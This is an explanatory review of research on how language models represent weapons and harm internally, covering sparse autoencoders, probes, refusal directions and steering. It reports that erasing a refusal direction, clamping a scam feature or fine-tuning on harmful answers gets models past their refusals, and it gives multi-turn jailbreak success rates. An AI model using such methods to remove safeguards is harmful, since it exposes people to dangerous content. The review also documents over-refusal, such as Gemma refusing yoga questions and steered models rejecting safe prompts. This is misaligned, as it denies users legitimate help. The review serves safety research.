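# Weapons-related features inside language models and their use in refusing harmful requests

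## Activations, features and probes: the background

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models further to hold conversations, answer questions and decline some requests. Developers especially want models to decline requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But they also want models to answer microbiology students, who may type the same words as someone seeking a weapon.

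A request's wording is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe giving o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, two differently worded requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. o3 answered the drier one in full and refused the blunter one.

While a model reads a request, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that these numbers contain information about the subject of the request and often about whether the request is harmful. A safeguard could use that information directly. How well it would work depends on what information the numbers contain and how the safeguard extracts it.

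### From text to activations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes the result at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that was already there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this for the token at position i as

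x̃_i = x_i + Attn(x_1, …, x_i)

next x_i = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation, written h from here on. The model converts the vector from the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

The activation at the last token of a question contains information about the whole question, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). A detector can therefore often read the activation at a single position instead of at every token.

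### Concepts as directions

The numbers in an activation can't be interpreted one by one, because each concept is spread across many numbers that also contribute to other concepts. Researchers usually rely instead on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If an activation lies far along the furriness direction, the model is representing the input as strongly involving fur. The dot product of the direction w and the activation h, written w·h, measures how far along the activation lies. It is calculated by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results.

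The superposition hypothesis explains how a model could represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, each of which interferes only slightly with the rest. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that, under this hypothesis, the number of features a linear readout can recover may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

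The linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation, and probably only that. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version, in which every feature is a clean and universal direction, is almost certainly false for these models. Many individual concepts, including sentiment and refusal, still fit a direction well enough to predict and alter behaviour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that definitions have shifted from paper to paper, and recommends that any claim of linear representation specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts used for testing. That seems right for weapons too, because the claim that a model has a "weapons direction" means little without those details.

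### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. In the notation of Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, with ReLU as the nonlinearity, it consists of two equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation h into a much longer list z with one entry per feature. W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a fixed offset.

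Training minimizes the squared error between h and ĥ plus a sparsity penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) computes this penalty by multiplying each feature's activity by the length of its decoder column, adding up the results and scaling the total by a constant λ. The penalty encourages the SAE to explain each activation with few features. Without it, the SAE could spread every concept across the whole dictionary.

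As a toy example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the SAE has three features, labelled "pathogens", "weapons" and "cooking". A historian asks how a government destroyed its stock of anthrax, and at the last token h = (3, 2). The encoder rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with offsets −1, −1 and 0. Before ReLU, the three results are 3 − 1 = 2, 2 − 1 = 1 and −3 − 2 = −5. ReLU turns the last into zero, so z = (2, 1, 0), which means the pathogens feature is fairly active, the weapons feature is somewhat active and the cooking feature is off. Let the decoder columns be the same three directions and b_dec = (0.5, 0.5). Then ĥ = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + (0.5, 0.5) = (2.5, 1.5). This differs from h by 0.5 in each place, so the squared error is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, for a total loss of 0.8.

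Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active across ten million tokens.

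People or other models label each feature afterwards by examining the texts on which it is most active. One labelled feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was related to producing biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of such features, since knowing about a thing differs from doing it. Likewise, the weapons feature was active on the historian's question, although nothing was wrong with the question.

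### Probes

A linear probe starts from the other end. The researcher already has the concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier on the activations:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a learned direction and b is a learned offset. The function sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. With h = (3, 2) from before, w = (0.5, 1) and b = −3, the sum is 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5, and p is about 0.62. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the historian's question, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through.

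Probes take little extra compute, because the model has already computed h and the probe adds only one multiplication per number in the activation. This is why some companies have begun to run probes in production. Their weakness is that they depend on their training examples. If every harmful example concerns pathogens and every harmless one concerns holiday plans, training may well produce a probe that detects pathogens rather than harm, and it will still score very well on more examples of the same kind.

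### Reading, writing and retraining

A probe computes a number from the model's activations without changing the model's computation, and another part of the system determines how to use that number. An SAE can work the same way.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher adds a direction to the activations, and all later computation uses the altered values. Clamping is a form of steering that uses an SAE, in which the researcher fixes one feature at a chosen value. Clamping the toy weapons feature to zero subtracts one unit of its direction, which changes h from (3, 2) to (3, 1). The probe above would then give about 0.38. Researchers can add the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that they make only the intended change, as Assogba and colleagues do in their own form of steering. They also show that shifting a set of SAE features by fixed amounts is equivalent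 to adding a single vector, which can be computed in advance. Clamping differs slightly because the size of the change depends on how active the feature was.

In the best-known demonstration of steering a model with a feature, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest normal value. The model began to describe itself as the bridge and, according to Anthropic's announcement of the research, brought the bridge up in answer to almost any query. Strongly amplifying a feature can therefore change what a model does, even in conversations where the change is unwanted.

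Retraining makes a lasting change to the model's weights, the fixed numbers that produce the activations. One form of retraining, unlearning, aims to remove knowledge from the model. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) describe a method called RMU, which trains a model until texts from a "forget" collection produce random activations, while texts from a "retain" collection produce the same activations as before. They note that RMU takes a lot of computation and that it is hard to tell from the new weights what changed. Removing the knowledge also makes it unavailable to people with legitimate uses for it, such as students.

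### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction largely governs whether a chat model refuses. They studied 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the learned weights). For each model they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(h on harmful) − mean(h on harmless)

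They computed this at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the version that did best in validation tests. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, one of the 13 models, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. When the direction was erased, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues give good reason not to treat the refusal direction as the model's own estimate of harm. In three open models, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the very end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. At the first position, requests grouped mainly by whether they were harmful, even when the model had wrongly answered or wrongly refused them. At the second, they grouped by whether the model refused. The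 team then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and steered the model's activations. Steering along the harmfulness direction turned the answer towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no.

Later work has also cast doubt on the 2024 paper's claim that a single direction governs refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions able to govern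 refusal. Yet steering along any of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. This result matters more to developers because it shows that strengthening refusal does not by itself make a model better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

### Subject, hazard and intent

A detector that responds to dangerous requests could be tracking the subject of the request, the hazard of the answer, or the intent of the person asking. The hazard is how far the answer would help someone cause serious harm, whoever receives it. A weapons subject, a hazardous answer and a harmful intent often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each also frequently occurs without the others. The question about the anthrax stock has a weapons subject and a harmless answer. A question about laboratory technique may never mention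 weapons and still call for a hazardous answer. Someone who plans to cause serious harm may ask only for the date of a treaty.

Most test sets cannot distinguish a model that understands intent from one that reacts to other cues in the prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when benign and malicious prompts are collected separately, the malicious ones may be more technical or more specific, and a model that reacts to those cues will appear to understand intent. Its benchmark contains 115 sets, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, along with four paraphrases of the dual-use version. A dual-use request is one whose answer serves legitimate work but could also serve harm. Models with similar average safety differed considerably in how often they stayed safe on all three versions of a task.

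A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it is given. If a student and an attacker send identical text in identical conversations, the model computes identical activations, and no probe or feature can separate them. A probe can detect intent only when it shows in the text. Yuan and colleagues sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious using the prompt alone. They concede that intent is partly subjective and that their classifier tended to label dual-use prompts as malicious.

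OpenAI shifted the focus of its safety training from the user's intent to the danger of the response. Each response receives a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored between 0 and 1, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however innocent the question sounded. The policy's test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. Stated intent still counts. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to others.

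### Counting mistakes

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags, here 189 of 10,000, or 1.89%. A company can measure its flag rate without knowing which requests were harmful. When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is close to the FPR.

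More than half of the 189 flags fall on harmless requests, even though these figures look good. The share of false flags is much higher when harmful requests are rarer. With 100 harmful requests in a million and the same two rates, the detector raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Small differences in FPR therefore matter a great deal in practice.

Both rates depend on the threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the fraction of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful example scores higher. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

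A probe can have a high AUROC and still be a bad detector. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. On the standard evaluation, position in the conversation and text lengths were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's activations. Probes trained the usual way flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection. Adding only closely matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to between 4% and 27% in applications included in that data. Any probe, including one for weapons, can rely on similarly irrelevant cues if its harmful and harmless examples differ in more than harm.

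### Two datasets that recur

Much of the research on weapons knowledge relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of four-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions test knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous information, and they exclude anything sensitive. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while Khoriaty and colleagues describe a version with 3,668 and test on its 1,273 biology questions.

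Li and colleagues caution that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps. WMDP also contains no users or requests, so it can measure whether a method suppressed knowledge of a subject, but it can't measure anything about intent.

Researchers often use WildChat for harmless data. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), for instance, takes 11,000 harmless test examples from it. To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's chat models to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected just over a million between April 2023 and May 2024. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge late spikes in daily traffic and excludes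 everything from September 2024 on to avoid most of the material that is not really conversation.

Researchers have to filter WildChat before using it as harmless text, because at least one of two automatic classifiers marked 10.46% of user turns as toxic, mostly for sexual content. The mix of requests is a larger problem. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 61.9% of opening messages asked for help with writing, much of it creative, and only 6.3% asked for factual information. A weapons detector can therefore have a very low false-positive rate on WildChat and still flag a large share of microbiologists' questions.

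## Locating weapons and harm representations inside a model

Researchers look for weapons-related information inside a model in two ways. They can inspect a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or they can trace its effects by measuring or changing it and seeing what happens to the model's output. Inspection is enough to find a weapons feature, but researchers need to trace its effects to learn whether it plays a role in refusing a request.

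### The biological weapons feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to part of Claude 3 Sonnet's training data. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The team therefore measured how the loss fell as compute increased, and used the trend to decide how long to train the SAE with 34 million features.

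There were too many features to read through, so the team mostly searched by giving the model a prompt about a concept and looking at the features that were most active on particular tokens, with the help of labels written by a model. A single prompt often turned up features for punctuation or individual words, so the team used sets of prompts and kept the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on contrasting ones. They also looked at features with similar directions to ones they already knew, and ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's next word.

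One feature in the largest SAE is labeled "Developing biological weapons". Templeton and colleagues print five fragments from the texts that activated it most. The fragments discuss why biological agents might appeal to an attacker, why such agents are hard to detect, and how many pathogens could be weapons, and one mentions anthrax. They read like public-health briefings and forum arguments, and none looks like a request for help.

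That is unsurprising, because the SAE's training data contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. The fragments are good evidence that the feature tracks a subject in ordinary prose, but they do not show how active it would be on a student's question or on a hazardous request that avoids the usual vocabulary.

The feature may also respond to requests, since Templeton and colleagues found that features often respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it. A feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, was active on discussions of vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. This would help a detector identify a kind of request that was missing from its training data, but it would also make requests harder to distinguish from lectures, because the feature would respond to both.

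The team also tested whether some of these features affect what the model writes. When they clamped a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that it would ordinarily have refused. Their section on dangerous content has no such test for the biological weapons feature, so its evidence about that feature comes from inspection alone.

Templeton and colleagues argue that any model trained on varied text should have features like these, which is partly why they warn against inferring much from them. They also say their work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety. Testing that takes other experiments, such as clamping a biology feature in a smaller model or training bioweapons classifiers on features. The team was more interested in when the features are active, particularly which ones must be active or inactive for Claude to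 give advice on producing CBRN weapons. Knowing this might allow a developer to suppress the right features and be highly confident that the model would not give such advice.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Such a safeguard would need the dictionary to contain the right features, but even the largest SAE had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. To check whether a concept had a feature, they ran a short phrase containing the concept through the model and took the five most active features at the last token. A model then described each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

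Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. The team measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that were ever active). The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so that frequency was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion live features for an even chance. Biological weapons in general are evidently mentioned often enough to have a feature, but an obscure pathogen may well not be.

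A model may know about a dangerous subject even if a search of its features finds none for that subject. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A probe might still find information that has no feature of its own, because it uses the whole activation and doesn't depend on the dictionary. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding the rest with the same methods would have taken much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

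Features can also split into narrower ones in larger SAEs. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponds to eleven in the largest. If weapons features split in the same way, the feature labelled "Developing biological weapons" may cover only part of the subject.

To test how well features match their labels, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate roughly 1,000 examples for each of four features, none of them about weapons. The text fitted the label well where the feature was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active, so a detector with a low threshold would pick up more unrelated text. The team had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept appears, because it is hard to generate an unbiased collection of texts about a concept. That reliability determines how many hazardous requests a detector would miss.

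### Features that push a model towards refusal

Templeton and colleagues did trace one refusal. When the prompt asked how to make an illegal drug, they ranked Claude 3 Sonnet's features by attribution, an estimate of how much each contributed to the word "cannot" in the reply. For feature j, with activity z_j and direction d_j,

attribution_j = z_j × (d_j · g)

Here g is the gradient, a vector that gives how fast the model's preference for "cannot" changes with each number in the activation. The top feature was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

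*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which grew out of a two-week research project, applied a related method to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. The researchers wanted to know what leads the model to produce its refusal direction. They extracted that direction at layer 15 with the method of Arditi and colleagues and measured how far the activation at the end of the prompt lay along it. They then computed the gradient of this measurement with respect to the activations at layer 5, much earlier in the model. Each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with that gradient, added up over the prompt's tokens i:

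score_j = Σ_i (d_j · g_i)

Unlike attribution, this score leaves out the feature's activity. In the toy dictionary from the background section, the historian's question produced activities of 2 for pathogens, 1 for weapons and 0 for cooking. Suppose g = (1, 2) at the last token, and ignore the other tokens. The scores are then 1 for pathogens, 2 for weapons and −3 for cooking, while the attributions are 2, 2 and 0. Attribution estimates what each feature contributed on this prompt, whereas the score estimates what would happen if someone turned the feature up. The score can therefore pick out features that are currently off, such as cooking.

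The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that they expected the model to come close to refusing. One asked how to run a wet-lab experiment to test the effect of a new bacterium, and the model answered it normally. The five highest-scoring features included ones they summarised as death, infectious disease, medicine and apocalypse. They then added the infectious disease feature's direction to the activations at layer 5, at the feature's highest recorded strength and only on the prompt tokens. The model refused, citing the risk of working with a potentially dangerous pathogen. Adding the death feature also produced a refusal.

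Increasing the activity of a feature for infectious disease was enough to make the model refuse a question it otherwise answered. This plausibly explains how some false refusals arise, since a microbiologist's questions would probably activate that feature all the time.

The evidence comes from a few hand-written prompts, and the researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily. In a check on another of the prompts, about hugging, randomly chosen features affected the refusal measure less than the top-scoring ones did, which suggests that the method selects relevant features. The labels were less reliable; the automatic label for the "death" feature mentioned protests and law enforcement, and the researchers replaced it after looking at the texts that activated the feature most. A commenter on the post objected to treating the wording of the refusals as evidence, since a model may begin to refuse before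 it produces a justification. That objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the gradients.

The third prompt asked how to get a client to pay for a service by transferring money, and adding a feature for scams made Gemma refuse. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, amplifying a scam feature instead led the model to write the scam. The two experiments used different models, layers, prompts and strengths, any of which might explain the difference. A feature's label evidently doesn't determine whether amplifying it will produce a refusal or the harmful content, so anyone hoping to make a model refuse by amplifying a weapons feature would have to test for both.

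Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later Anthropic model, appears to have a step between recognising a weapons subject and refusing. When a user asks for instructions for making a bomb, features related to bombs and weapons activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which make the first word of a refusal more likely. The harmful-request features are active mainly in conversations, while the features that feed into them are active mainly in ordinary text. Anthropic's later training seems to have built a general category of harmful requests from subjects the model had already learned. A weapons feature would then be one of several inputs to a decision about the request. However, tracing gives a satisfactory explanation for only some prompts, so it can't show how often refusals happen this way.

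Zhao and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues in which an SAE also seemed to have separate features for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness features often corresponded to dangerous words in the prompt. If they track only those words, they would detect harmful requests little better than a keyword filter does.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Zhao and colleagues looked for a more general representation of harm in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They compared the end of the user's instruction with the end of the prompt, which are separated by formatting tokens. Removing those tokens reduced Llama 3's refusals of a standard set of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%, and reduced refusals in the other two models by smaller amounts. This suggested that the refusal signal forms mostly after the instruction ends.

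The team extracted a direction at each position by subtracting averages:

v_harm = mean(h on harmful) − mean(h on harmless), at the last token of the instruction

v_refuse = mean(h on refused) − mean(h on answered), at the last token of the prompt

They also gave each instruction a harmfulness score, based on its activation at the instruction's last token. At every layer they computed

s = cos(h, mean on harmful) − cos(h, mean on harmless)

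and then averaged s over the layers. Here cos is the cosine similarity, so a positive score means that the activation is closer to the average harmful instruction than to the average harmless one. In Llama 2, the score was clearly low for harmless instructions that the model had wrongly refused, and still positive for many harmful ones that it had wrongly answered.

Both the harmfulness direction (v_harm) and the refusal direction (v_refuse) can cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding v_harm to harmless instructions at the best layer produced refusals 94% of the time, compared with 100% for v_refuse. v_harm was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The team suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to trigger a refusal. The two directions are far from identical, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

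Counting refusals can't show that the two directions represent different things, since steering along either can make a model refuse. The team therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that recognising harm and refusing would call for opposite answers. On harmless requests, only the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer. The same was true when the team subtracted the directions from harmful instructions. In Qwen2, subtracting v_harm turned "Certainly" into "No", but subtracting v_refuse did not. The other models gave similar results, though the team had to reword the added question for some of them.

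This is strong evidence that v_harm affects the model's assessment of harm. The evidence that v_refuse leaves the assessment unchanged is weaker. "No" is a refusal-like word, so a push towards refusing could keep the answer at "No" even if the assessment had changed. The team also added v_harm only to the tokens before the question, but added v_refuse to the whole prompt because v_refuse had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone.

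The model's representation of harmfulness also differs by type of harm. The team computed separate directions for different categories of harmful instruction in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the average for its refusal direction was 0.89. The team then repeated the question test on harmful instructions about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting either that category's own harmfulness direction or the one for adult content produced "No" in 100% of cases, compared with 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average of all the categories.

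The study tested harm in general, with no separate test for weapons, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The differences between categories suggest that a direction built from general harmful instructions could transfer poorly to weapons requests, so a developer would do better to include weapons examples from the start.

### Latent Guard and false refusals

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages, and it flags any instruction with a positive score. Like a probe, it needs no separate model.

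They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The test prompts were harmless ones that a chat model had wrongly refused and harmful ones that it had wrongly answered. Some of the harmful prompts were worded plainly, and others were disguised with an added string of text, persuasive wording or a prompt template. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

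| Chat model | Detector | Refused harmless | Answered harmful | Added text | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4 | 45.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 37.3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 78.5 | 59.3 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 59.4 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 |
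| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 91.6 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Latent Guard was better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and equal in one. The "refused harmless" column is the most relevant to false refusals. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. A developer could use the harmfulness score to catch mistakes like this and let the model answer.

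These are easy cases, though, from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain words such as "kill" and "strangle". An answer about leaving a job would not help anyone build a weapon, but an answer about handling a pathogen might help both a hospital laboratory and an attacker. These results don't show what score a question like that would get.

The test prompts also resembled the examples used to build Latent Guard. The harmless examples came from a pool that included other XSTest questions that the models had answered. The pool of harmful examples included prompts that the models had refused, taken from the same benchmark as the answered harmful prompts in the test.

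Latent Guard did worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and AI systems, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 92.6% of safe examples and 47.2% of unsafe ones. The Llama 3 version of Latent Guard scored 83.5% and 31.7%, and the Qwen2 version 80.1% and 34.0%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe examples but classified only 35.3% of safe ones correctly. A system that refused everything this version flagged would therefore refuse about 65% of safe requests, compared with about 7% for Llama Guard 3.

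The Qwen2 version caught only 37.2% of cases in the violence category of an OpenAI moderation dataset. Adding a small number of examples from the category being tested, 50 in one case, raised its accuracy on violence to 88.3%, above Llama Guard 3's 75.5%. These figures cover only unsafe categories, so they don't show whether the extra examples also raised the false-positive rate. For weapons, that rate would be the important number, because the harmless text most similar to the new examples would be legitimate science.

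The harmfulness score was also more robust to fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models then began to answer other harmful instructions, but the scores for those instructions hardly changed. A detector that reads the earlier position could therefore keep working after such fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals.

### When the user states a harmful purpose

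In most of these experiments, the wording of the request changed along with how harmful it was. An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) kept the question the same and changed only the user's stated purpose. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement but only 48.1% correctly with it, about the same as guessing.

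The model still represented the correct answers internally. A feature for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The problem arose in the attention heads, the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention step. Some heads normally pick out the correct option and bring its letter forward. After a harmful statement, harm-detecting features interacted with a feature called "refuse and redirect", which reduced these heads' attention to the correct option. In ordinary conversations, the refuse-and-redirect feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

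This result affects how to interpret scores on tests such as WMDP. A model's multiple-choice score can fall to chance while its activations still identify most of the right answers. A low score is therefore not enough to show that the model lacks the knowledge, at least when something in the prompt suggests harm.

It also shows that a model's internal processing can respond to a user's stated intent. The base model, without Anthropic's further training, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. Anthropic doesn't know whether the further training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

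The researchers found only part of the mechanism. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answers, though amplifying it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. They suggest that harm detection may be spread over many layers. They also found that parts of the activations that their dictionary doesn't capture interact with the refuse-and-redirect feature. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

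The refuse-and-redirect feature is not specific to malicious users either. The researchers found that it interacts similarly with a feature for users who list medical symptoms, whom the model typically refers to a doctor instead of diagnosing. A safeguard that treated the refuse-and-redirect feature's activity as a sign of bad intent could therefore flag patients as well as attackers.

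## Steering and clamping features to refuse or suppress

A developer could try to build a safeguard by amplifying or suppressing a model's features. Researchers have amplified features linked to refusal so that a model declines more harmful requests. They have also suppressed features linked to hazardous subjects so that a model can no longer answer questions about them. Both approaches work to some degree in small open models, but the difficulty is that the model also loses other abilities.

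### Amplifying a refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer 6, where the training loss was far lower than at the other layers they tried. To find candidate features, they used a single prompt asking for a manual on making a petrol bomb. Phi-3 Mini refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

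To find out which of these features affected refusal, the team clamped each to 12 while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised ones. Most features made little difference. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58% to 97%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from about 6% to 65%. Feature 20528 had the next largest effect, with the model refusing 84% of unsafe prompts and 18% of safe ones.

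The team used feature 22373 for most of their experiments, at clamp values of 10 and 12. The table gives results, as percentages, for the full WildGuard test, the harmless questions in XSTest, and two tests of ordinary ability, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

| Setting | Unsafe refused (WildGuard) | Safe refused (WildGuard) | Safe refused (XSTest) | MMLU correct | GSM8K correct |
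|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Written safety instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 | 76.9 |

Setting feature 22373 to 12 made Phi-3 Mini refuse nearly every unsafe prompt, but also two thirds of the safe ones. The gap between its refusal rates on unsafe and safe WildGuard prompts, a rough measure of how well it tells them apart, shrank from 52 percentage points to 28. Using feature 20528 instead widened the gap to 60 points. Feature 22373 had the strongest effect on refusals, but it is a poor choice if false refusals also matter.

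A written safety instruction at the start of the conversation barely lowered scores on the ability tests, though it caused more false refusals on XSTest than steering did. It was also slightly more effective than steering against an automated attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. The attack succeeded in 55.9% of conversations with the unmodified model, 32.6% with feature 22373 set to 12, and 29.4% with the written instruction.

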